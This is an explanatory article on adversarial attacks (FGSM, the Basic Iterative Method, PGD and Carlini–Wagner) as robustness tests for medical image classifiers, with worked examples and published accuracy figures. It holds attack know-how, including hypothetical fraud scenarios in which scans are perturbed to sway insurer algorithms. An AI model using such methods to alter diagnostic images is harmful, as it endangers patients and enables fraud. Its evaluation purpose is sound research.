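# The Basic Iterative Method and Carlini–Wagner attacks as tests of medical image classifiers

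## What does an adversarial attack measure in a medical image classifier, and what does FGSM do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. For a medical image classifier, the input is a scan or photograph, such as a retinal image, a chest X-ray or a close-up of a mole. The change is often too small for a person to see, but a model that rated the mole malignant may now rate it benign with high confidence. An adversarial attack is the procedure that computes the change. Researchers mostly run attacks on their own models, as a test. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), the simplest attack in common use. Later attacks search more thoroughly, and a classifier that resists one attack can fail badly under another.

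### From pixels to a loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) cropped every image to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 150,528 numbers. They took a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and retrained it for one diagnosis at a time, to distinguish diabetic eye disease that needs referral from cases that don't, a collapsed lung from no finding, or a malignant mole from a benign one.

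The network's last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2 and 0 become 88% and 12%. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class, so it rises from about 0.13 to 4.6 as that probability falls from 88% to 1%.

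Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The attack needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which is again 150,528 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if one pixel value increased. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can calculate all of them in one pass.

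### Why anyone would alter a scan

The obvious motive for attacking a medical classifier is money. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and they point out that American providers already choose the billing codes that pay best. If an insurer required an algorithm to confirm each diagnosis before it paid, a dermatologist who earns a fee per procedure could perturb images of borderline moles until the algorithm approved surgery. A company running a cancer trial could similarly perturb the chest scans used to measure tumour size. An insurer could perturb mildly positive retinal images so that the algorithm classified them as negative, and then pay for fewer operations.

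Finlayson and colleagues call these scenarios, which depend on automated gatekeeping that the paper expected in the future, hypothetical. They argue that a cheat who sent in somebody else's scan could be caught, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints and an insurer could compare the scan with the patient's earlier ones. A perturbed version of the patient's own scan would pass that check. Because specialists disagree on borderline cases, a human reviewer might not notice that the verdict was wrong. Ma and colleagues add sabotage, in which an attacker alters an image to cause a misdiagnosis.

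Adversarial attacks are useful tests even if nobody is expected to tamper with the images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attack searches for the bad input directly. If a thorough search finds no failures, ordinary noise is unlikely to cause them. But a classifier that fails under attack may still handle a grainy scan well, because models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

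### Goals, knowledge and budget

An adversarial test needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class. This difference matters a lot when there are many classes, but disappears in a two-class task such as malignant versus benign, because pushing the image away from one class pushes it towards the other.

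A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack works without them, perhaps by querying the model and observing its outputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that these terms have been used inconsistently, so a careful paper states what its attacker can access. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should not depend on keeping its algorithm secret, and that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. Secrecy would be hard to maintain in medicine anyway because, as Finlayson and colleagues observe, nearly all of the most successful published medical classifiers start from a small set of public networks.

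An attack is limited by a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change it may make under a stated norm. A norm measures the size of the whole change with one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank two changes in opposite order. In an image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, shifting every value by one grey level out of 255 gives an L∞ norm of about 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 1.5. Changing just two values from 0 to 1 instead gives a slightly smaller L2 norm, about 1.4, but an L∞ norm of 1, the maximum.

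Most work on medical images uses L∞ and writes ε in 255ths of the pixel range, because an 8-bit image has 256 levels, 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues justified very small budgets on the grounds that 8-bit storage discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a smaller change. Comparing budgets across papers requires accounting for the pixel scale. An ε of 8 on pixel values from 0 to 255 equals 8/255 on values from 0 to 1. Ma and colleagues rescaled their images to run from −1 to 1, where one grey level spans 2/255, so a budget of 1/255 on that scale would be only half a grey level.

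Norm budgets don't cover everything a real attacker could do, such as rotating the image or sticking something on the lens. Carlini and colleagues concede that these budgets are a highly limited model of real threats, but argue that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

### What a failed attack means

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack at a stated budget. Ideally, we would measure the worst case, which is the share of images for which no change within the budget produces an error. Testing every possible change is infeasible, because even if each of the 150,528 values could only go up by ε, go down by ε or stay the same, the number of possible images would have more than 70,000 digits.

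An attack searches for adversarial examples and can miss some that exist. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 clean images right, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 50 of those 90. The tester reports a robust accuracy of 40%, but the remaining 40 images may also have adversarial examples within the budget that the attack did not find. If a better attack breaks 38 of those 40, the measured robust accuracy drops to 2%, although the model has not changed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack.

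In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out that the loss a particular attack achieves underestimates the true worst-case loss. They call the gap between the two the model's obscurity to that attack. The gap can be very large. One published defence for photographs, which placed a denoiser in front of the classifier, kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its inventors had used but 0% under a better search for adversarial examples. A second defence fell from 75% to below 10%. Uesato and colleagues argue that before trusting a good score, one should ask whether the evaluation would have found adversarial examples if any existed.

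A mathematical proof can supply the missing lower bound by guaranteeing that no change within the budget alters the classification of a given image. Proof is better evidence where it is available, but Carlini and colleagues note that verifying even modestly sized networks is often computationally intractable. A proof about one set of images also does not extend to the next patient's. Robustness therefore mostly has to be measured with attacks, and the reliability of the resulting figure depends on how strong the attack is.

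### The Fast Gradient Sign Method

FGSM rests on one approximation. Write J(x) for the loss on image x with its correct label, g for the gradient of that loss with respect to the image, and δ for the change to the image. If δ is small, the loss behaves roughly like a straight slope:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible, with no δᵢ bigger than ε in either direction. Under an L∞ budget each pixel value has its own allowance, and spending one takes nothing from the others. The problem therefore falls apart into n separate ones, all trivial. Where gᵢ is positive, raise the pixel value by the full ε; where it is negative, lower it by the full ε. That gives the whole method:

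x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Each term then contributes ε times the absolute value of gᵢ, so the predicted rise in the loss is

ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves the general version, in which the norm used for the budget determines which norm of the gradient matters. With an L2 budget, the predicted rise is ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient, and the best change follows the gradient itself rather than its sign.

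Suppose the 224 × 224 × 3 image has values from 0 to 1 and the average absolute gradient is 0.01. Moving one typical pixel value across its entire range would then shift the loss by only 0.01. But FGSM changes all 150,528 values at once, so with ε = 1/255, a single grey level, the predicted rise in loss is 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If the model gave the correct diagnosis 90% probability, its loss would rise from about 0.1 to about 6.0, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.25%.

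Random noise of the same size has almost no effect by comparison. If a coin toss decides whether each value moves up or down one grey level, the contributions to the loss mostly cancel, whereas FGSM's all have the same sign and add up. If every gradient is 0.01 in size, the noise typically shifts the loss by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than FGSM does.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this adding-up to explain adversarial examples. In a linear model, the effect of the perturbation can grow in proportion to the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε, and they argued that neural networks are close enough to linear to have the same weakness. For logistic regression, which is a linear model, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging change that the budget allows. Their logistic regression model had a 1.6% error rate when classifying handwritten 3s and 7s, which rose to 99%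 after FGSM at ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. GoogLeNet, a deep network, changed its answer on a photograph of a panda at ε = 0.007.

For deep networks, the prediction holds only for small steps, over which the loss stays close to linear. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on 50,000 photographs against the Inception v3 network. The smallest budget, 2 grey levels, halved its accuracy. If the loss were linear, a budget of 32 would raise it sixteen times as much, but accuracy stayed at about the same level up to 32. It approached zero only near 128, when the noise had also made the pictures unrecognisable to people.

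Papers disagree about how linear networks are over short distances. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight path from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crosses many separate linear pieces of the network's function, more than paths in random directions tend to. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* reports that first-order predictions closely match its experiments. Both could be right, because a first-order prediction stays accurate across many pieces if the slope barely changes from one to the next. Medical classifiers may differ from others here. Ma and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found it far steeper for medical images than for natural ones. Steepness helps FGSM because a large gradient means a large predicted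 rise in loss at a tiny ε, but the prediction can still be inaccurate if the slope changes along the path.

The result can differ from what the formula suggests in two smaller ways. First, pixel values have to stay within the valid range, so an implementation clips them, and a step that would darken the black border of an X-ray has no effect. Second, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong answer; the correct class can lose probability and still come first.

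FGSM became the usual first test because it needs only one gradient computation per image. The earlier L-BFGS attack ran a numerical optimisation for every image and repeated it with different settings until one worked. The CleverHans library made FGSM even easier to use by providing it as a single function call, as *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents. Its inventors wanted FGSM as evidence for their linear explanation and as a fast source of training examples. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, later wrote that it was never meant as a strong attack for evaluating robustness and that nobody should use it as the only one. Many defences score almost perfectly against it. In some of them, the gradient at the original image points in a useless direction even though adversarial examples exist within the budget, a condition known as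 gradient masking. Iterative attacks can recover because they recompute the gradient at each step, but FGSM computes it only once.

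## How does the Basic Iterative Method improve on a single step?

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) splits FGSM's one large step into many small ones and computes a new gradient before each. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it in a 2016 paper, where they also ran FGSM on 50,000 photographs. Wiyatno and colleagues note that BIM is also called iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM.

### The algorithm

Besides the budget ε, BIM needs a step size, α, and a number of steps. It runs as follows:

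1. Start at the unaltered image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image, using the correct label.
3. Move every pixel value by α, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Clip the result, so that every value stays within ε of the original image and inside the valid pixel range.
5. Return to step 2 with the new image, until the steps run out.

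In symbols, with gₙ for the gradient at the current image xₙ, and x₀ the original:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ xₙ + α · sign(gₙ) }

The attack always clips relative to the original image, so the maximum change to each pixel doesn't grow with the number of steps. With ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. A value of 3, in the dark border of an X-ray, can end anywhere from 0 to 11.

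Kurakin and colleagues set α to one grey level and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε as the number of steps. That makes 10 steps for ε = 8, 20 for ε = 16 and 36 for ε = 32. They chose this rule by judgement, to give each pixel value enough steps to reach its limit while keeping the computation manageable. However, the rule leaves little room for changes of direction. At ε = 16, a value that always moves the same way reaches its limit after 16 steps, leaving four spare. Each step in the wrong direction uses two spare steps, one to take it and one to undo it, so a value that starts with more than two wrong steps can't reach the opposite limit in time.

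Later users often run BIM for many more steps than the original rule gives. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), a study of models that process images and text together, used 500 steps at ε = 8/255, where the rule gives 10.

Like FGSM, BIM approximates the loss as linear, but only over a step of size α rather than the whole of ε. It recomputes the gradient before each new step.

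### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and a and b are the changes to them, each between −1 and 1. The classifier has two classes. Its margin, m, is the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit:

m(a, b) = 0.4 − a − 0.2b + 1.5ab

The model misclassifies the image when m is below 0. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss depends only on m and rises as m falls, so an attack raises the loss by lowering m. For the unaltered image, a and b are both 0 and m is 0.4, which gives the correct class a probability of 60%.

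The slope of m is −1 + 1.5b in the direction of a, and −0.2 + 1.5a in the direction of b. At the start these are −1 and −0.2, so a small increase in either pixel lowers the margin. FGSM therefore raises both by the full budget, to (1, 1). If the slopes stayed constant, the margin there would be 0.4 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.8, a clear misclassification. But the term 1.5ab, which had no effect on the slopes at the start, now adds 1.5, so the true margin is 0.7. The model gives the correct class a probability of 67%, which is higher than before the attack.

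The FGSM step fails because of the change in b. At the start, the margin's slope in b is only a fifth as steep as its slope in a, but FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, so it moves both pixels equally far. Raising a alone would have brought the margin to −0.6. A shorter FGSM step wouldn't have helped, because the margin never drops below 0.16 along the diagonal where a equals b.

BIM with α = 0.25 sets off in the same direction and then turns:

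| Position (a, b) | Margin m | Slope for a | Slope for b | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.40 | −1.00 | −0.20 | raise a, raise b |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.19 | −0.63 | +0.18 | raise a, lower b |
| (0.5, 0) | −0.10 | −1.00 | +0.55 | raise a, lower b |
| (0.75, −0.25) | −0.58 | −1.38 | +0.93 | raise a, lower b |
| (1, −0.5) | −1.25 | −1.75 | +1.30 | a at its limit, lower b |

The first step takes a past about 0.13, beyond which increasing b raises the margin instead of lowering it. FGSM can't account for this because it computes its only gradient at (0, 0), where the slope for b is still negative. BIM computes its second gradient at (0.25, 0.25), after the slope has reversed, so it starts decreasing b. The model misclassifies the image from the second step onwards, and after the fourth it gives the correct class a probability of only 22%. Two more steps, with clipping holding a at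 1, would take b to −1 and the margin to −1.9, the lowest value within the budget.

The product term makes the effect of one pixel depend on the other. A linear model has no such terms, so its slopes never change, and BIM ends at the same corner as FGSM if given enough steps. More generally, BIM can improve on FGSM only if some gradient signs change within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that at small budgets the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to end close to where an iterative attack did.

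Real networks can also do better on FGSM images than on clean ones, although the known case has a different cause. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify attacked images correctly, by adding FGSM images to the training set of Inception v3. The trained network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 87.0% of images attacked with FGSM at ε = 16. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, and the resulting pattern was so regular that the network had learned to recognise the label from it. This effect, which the paper calls label leaking, disappeared under an iterative attack, presumably because the perturbations were more varied.

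### Aiming at the least likely class

BIM as described so far is untargeted, so on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the result can be a trivial error, such as one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version, the iterative least-likely-class method. It picks the class to which the model gives the lowest probability on the clean image, usually something very unlike the true class, and then lowers the loss for that label:

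xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ xₙ − α · sign(hₙ) }

Here hₙ is the gradient of the loss computed with the least likely class as the label. The minus sign is there because the goal is now to lower the loss, which raises the probability of the target class. The step size, number of steps and clipping are the same as before.

For a two-class diagnosis that the model gets right, both versions produce the same image, because the least likely class is the other class and so they compute the same signs at every step. With many classes, they can behave very differently.

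### What the extra steps gained on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues tested BIM and FGSM on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images and the same undefended Inception v3 network. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budgets, but accuracy then levelled off until ε = 32. BIM was more effective than FGSM at budgets below 48 grey levels but stopped improving above that. The researchers describe BIM's perturbations as much finer, leaving the image recognisable even at large budgets and not always using the whole budget. However, printing and photographing the images undid more of BIM's perturbations than FGSM's.

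*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* gives exact top-1 accuracy figures at smaller budgets, again on the validation set and without a defence. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's top-ranked label is correct. The FGSM row comes from a separately trained copy of the network that was slightly less accurate to begin with.

| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
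|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| BIM | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

A smaller test in the same paper compared all three attacks on one network, using 1,000 images and ε = 16. The network's error rate was 65% under FGSM, 78% under BIM and, to the nearest percent, 100% under the least-likely-class method. BIM therefore had a moderate advantage over FGSM.

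The last two rows of the table show that a BIM score can overstate a network's robustness, because BIM can miss many adversarial examples. At ε = 16, the network classified 25.9% of images correctly under BIM, but only 0.7% under the least-likely-class method with the same budget, step size and number of steps. Nearly all the images that seemed to withstand BIM therefore had adversarial examples within the budget. Raising the budget from 2 to 16 grey levels didn't solve the problem, as it lowered accuracy under BIM by less than six percentage points. These are early results from short runs.

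Recomputing the gradient mattered most against a network trained to resist single-step attacks. After adversarial training on a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class, Inception v3 kept 73.9% accuracy against that attack at ε = 16, close to its accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 23.2% under BIM, slightly below that of the undefended network, and to 1.5% under the iterative least-likely-class method. Someone who tested it only with one-step attacks would have concluded that the training had almost solved the problem.

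### How BIM relates to PGD

Medical papers often report projected gradient descent (PGD) alongside FGSM and BIM. In optimisation, PGD is any method that takes gradient steps and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, projects the result back to the nearest permitted point. Under an L∞ budget, clipping each pixel value separately gives the nearest permitted point, so BIM's clipping is a projection. Mądry and colleagues, who made PGD the standard attack, wrote that the multi-step version of FGSM "is essentially projected gradient descent".

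The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) always starts at the original image, while projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts at a random point within the perturbation budget. A tester can also restart PGD from several random points and count an image as robust only if every run fails.

One reason to measure the gradient away from the clean image is that sharp curvature near that image can hide the direction in which the loss rises. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found such curvature by plotting the loss around images. Taking a small random step before FGSM made the attack stronger on every model the paper tested, including those without adversarial training. Wiyatno and colleagues report that this single-gradient attack beat two-step BIM on an adversarially trained Inception v3.

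The other reason is that an iterative attack can settle at a poor local optimum. The two-pixel example has one at (−1, 1), where the margin is −0.3 and any small permitted change raises the margin. BIM happens to start on the better side, but with small steps, roughly a quarter of random starts would end at (−1, 1) instead. A single random start can do worse than BIM, but restarts help because the tester keeps the best result for the attacker.

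It is unclear how much random restarts add. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but reached very similar losses, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses, and that a model robust to PGD would therefore resist all such attacks.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports accuracy figures that show some benefit from using more steps and more starting points. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network attacked at ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 had 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and one start. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, to 90.4% with 20 starts instead, and to 89.3% with both. The 40-step run was arguably too short, because its steps of 0.01 can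 move a pixel value by at most 0.4, while the allowed range is up to 0.6 wide. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, another adversarially trained network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) shows a sharper contrast between adding steps and adding restarts. In the paper, an attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. The evaluator used a subset of 1,000 images, so sampling alone could explain a point or two of the drop, but probably not all of it. Most runs could still have reached similar losses, because an image that is barely classified correctly needs only one slightly better run to be misclassified.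 *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) likewise states that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against models trained for robustness.

### Why the two names get mixed up

BIM and PGD use the same update rule, so authors distinguish them in different ways. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) identifies the random start as the difference. *TabAttackBench* (2025) adds projection as a second difference, and Ma and colleagues also present projection as a feature of PGD in their study of medical classifiers. Treating projection as a difference seems to conflict with the original BIM formula, which clips after every step.

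Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) are inconsistent about how BIM differs from PGD in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, which describes a widely used software library. The library implements BIM as PGD without a random start. They then call projection the main difference between the two, although their entry on BIM has just described projecting back at each step. They also state that the original BIM aimed at the least likely class, but that was the separate targeted version.

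*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) labels BIM's update formula as PGD and includes no random start. A table in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) lists several studies that used FGSM, BIM and PGD as three separate attacks. Together, these attacks test a defence less broadly than the list suggests, because BIM and PGD may differ only in where they start. The number of steps, step size, starting point and number of restarts are much more informative than an attack's name.

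The starting point can occasionally determine whether the attack works. The BIM algorithm in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* is designed to increase the squared distance between the network's internal representation of the altered image and that of the clean one. It starts at the clean image, where both the distance and its gradient are zero, so with exact arithmetic the algorithm as written would never change the image. Any random start that changed the representation would normally avoid this problem.

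### The cost in gradients

FGSM computes one gradient per image, BIM computes one per step, and PGD computes one per step from each start. Each gradient takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to differentiate it. For 1,000 test images, FGSM takes 1,000 gradients, and BIM with its original settings takes 10,000 at ε = 8 or 20,000 at ε = 16. The 100-step, 20-start attack on MNIST would take two million, and 100 steps with 1,000 restarts would take 100 million.

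These totals assume that every run uses all its steps. A tester who only wants to know whether the model can be fooled may stop on an image at the first misclassification, which comes after two gradients in the two-pixel example. Robust models take the most computation to test because most of their images go through every allowed step and restart. The steps within a run must be done in sequence, since each gradient depends on the previous step, but separate restarts can run in parallel.

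Carlini and colleagues argue against running fewer steps to save computation, because hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. BIM looks for an error within a given budget ε, so a tester who wants to know how small a change would have been enough must run all the steps again for each smaller budget.

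## How does the Carlini–Wagner attack work?

The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack searches for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier output a chosen wrong class. The original version sets no limit on the size of the change, whereas FGSM and BIM raise the loss as far as they can within a fixed limit. The attack returns an altered image and its distance from the original. This distance is an upper bound on the true minimum, because a better search might find a smaller change that also works.

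In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced three versions of the attack, which measure the change to the image by its L2 norm, its L∞ norm or its L0 norm (the number of pixels altered). All three are targeted, meaning they aim for a specific wrong class. A tester who would accept any wrong class can run the attack once for each and keep the result that changes the image least. A two-class diagnosis has only one wrong class, so one run is enough.

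### The L2 objective

Ideally, the attack would minimise the distance on the condition that the model outputs the target class, t. Standard optimisers handle that condition badly, because the predicted class stays the same under small changes and then flips abruptly. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with a loss, f, that changes smoothly almost everywhere, and added it to the squared distance:

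minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and the constant c sets the weight of the loss relative to the distance. The loss compares logits:

f(x′) = max( highest logit of any other class − logit of t, −κ )

When the confidence parameter κ is 0, f is positive as long as another class scores higher than the target class. It falls as the gap narrows and stays at 0 once the target class has the highest score. Only the distance term then affects the search, moving the image back towards the original. The search therefore tends to settle on the border between two classes, where the target class scores only slightly higher than the other.

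A larger κ produces a more confident misclassification but requires a larger change to the image. With κ = 5, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 above every other, which in a two-class model means a probability of 99.3%. The paper's main results use κ = 0, though it also tests high values to produce adversarial examples that work on other models.

In the two-pixel example from the discussion of BIM, the target is the only other class, so f is simply the margin m, cut off at −κ. The table gives the point that minimises the objective for several values of c, with κ = 0:

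| c | Best point (a, b) | Margin m | L2 distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.12, 0.00) | 0.28 | 0.12 | still correct |
| 0.5 | (0.27, −0.05) | 0.12 | 0.27 | still correct |
| 1 | (0.36, −0.11) | 0.00 | 0.38 | on the border |
| 10 | (0.36, −0.11) | 0.00 | 0.38 | on the border |

If c is too small, the objective gives more weight to staying close to the original than to causing an error. When c is above about 0.625, the best point is the nearest error, near (0.36, −0.11), and increasing c further does not move it. BIM had already caused an error at an L2 distance of 0.5, but its fourth step ended at 1.12, almost three times as far from the original as the nearest error.

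The nearest error also depends on the norm. L∞ measures only the larger of the two pixel changes, so b can change as much as a without increasing the distance. Under L∞, the nearest error is near (0.31, −0.31), at a distance of about 0.31. Its L2 distance is 0.45, which is greater than that of the error the L2 attack found.

Raising κ to 0.5 moves the L2 solution out to about (0.65, −0.33), a distance of 0.73, and gives the wrong class a probability of 62%.

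### Solving it

Where BIM clips pixel values to the valid range, here 0 to 1, the C&W L2 attack writes each value in terms of a new variable, w, and searches over w:

x′ᵢ = ½ · (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid pixel. A w of 0 gives mid-grey, 0.5, while 2 gives 0.98 and −2 gives 0.02. A pixel that is exactly black or white, such as one in the black border of an X-ray, would need an infinite w, so the implementation stretches the scale very slightly. A step in w also changes a pixel much less near black, where tanh is almost flat, than in mid-grey.

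Carlini and Wagner saw a problem with each of two ways of clipping. Clipping after each step interferes with optimisers that use momentum, because they carry earlier movement forward. Clipping inside the objective avoids this, but a pixel pushed well past its limit then has a gradient of zero and can get stuck. In their tests on handwritten digits, with the logit loss and random target classes, clipping after each step did about 2% better than tanh on average distance, and clipping inside the objective did 18% worse. The tanh substitution is therefore a convenience and doesn't explain the attack's strength.

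The search uses Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each variable according to its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took longer.

The attack must also choose c. In theory, any sufficiently large value would work, as the two-pixel table suggests. In practice, when c is large, the first steps move quickly towards the target class with little regard to distance, and the attack can end at a poor solution. On the digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but those larger values changed the image more than necessary. The attack therefore uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works, raising the value after a failure and lowering it after a success. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best found with any c, and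 in 98% of cases the distance was within 30%.

When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 Adam steps in each. That is 200,000 gradients per image, compared with 10 for BIM at ε = 8. Most of those steps were probably unnecessary, since 1,000 were enough to get within 5% of the optimum 92% of the time. Like PGD, the L2 attack can restart from random points, which it chooses no further from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far.

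The search treats pixel values as continuous, so the attack finally has to round its result to whole grey levels. Rounding hardly affects a large FGSM perturbation, but C&W's changes can be small enough for it to matter. On ImageNet photographs with 268,203 values each, the untargeted L2 attack had a mean distance of 0.32. Spread evenly, that would be about a sixth of a grey level per value, and rounding would erase all of it. If rounding undoes the misclassification, the attack adjusts single values one level at a time until the image is misclassified again. The published success rates are for the rounded images.

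### Why the loss uses logits

FGSM and BIM normally use cross-entropy, which depends on probabilities. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out its gradient and point to the weakness. For two classes, with p as the probability of the correct class, their formula reduces to:

gradient of cross-entropy = −(1 − p) · gradient of the margin

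At the start of the two-pixel example p is 0.6, so the factor 1 − p is 0.4 and the gradient is not zero. Multiplying both logits by 1,000 leaves every image's classification unchanged, because the larger logit stays larger, but it raises the margin from 0.4 to 400. The wrong class's probability drops to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store. The computer therefore records the two probabilities as exactly 1 and 0, so the gradient is exactly zero and BIM never leaves the starting point. The margin's slopes, however, are now −1,000 and −200, which point in the same direction as before.

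Logits also help on ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses on an undefended digit classifier, including the same margin computed from probabilities instead of logits. With random target classes and the tanh substitution, the probability version found an adversarial example for 44% of images, compared with 100% for the logit version. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its mean distance was 25% greater than the logit version's.

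Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that a fixed c has to work along the whole path from the original image to the adversarial one. Along a straight line between the two, the target class's logit rises at a nearly constant rate, while its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and then steep. For one loss built on probabilities, they measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹, about 500,000 times larger, at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the decision boundary.

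The scale of a model's logits can still cause problems. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes the C&W loss as reducing the scaling problem, but cites severe failures on models with exceptionally large logits.

### Breaking defensive distillation

The Carlini–Wagner attack became known for defeating defensive distillation, one of the few defences of its time that seemed to give strong protection. Distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

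The method trains two networks of the same size. The first, called the teacher, learns from the ordinary labels, with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. The teacher then labels every training image with its probabilities, for example 80% for a seven and 20% for a one. The second network learns from these soft labels, again with its logits divided by T. When the second network classifies new images, T is set to 1.

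Training pushes the second network to give confident answers even after its logits are divided by T, so it learns logits roughly T times larger. This division is removed at test time. Carlini and Wagner found that the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 for the ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. At that scale, the softmax outputs usually round to 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the rest, and their gradients round to zero.

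None of the earlier attacks that Carlini and Wagner tried found adversarial examples on the distilled networks. Their own attacks succeeded on every image, for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, under all three norms. Varying the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on the digits had no visible effect on the mean L2 distance (the correlation was −0.05).

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That seems fair for the digits, where the mean L2 distance for random targets rose only from 1.76 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, or about 80%. Those changes were larger but still small, and the distilled network no longer appeared immune to attack.

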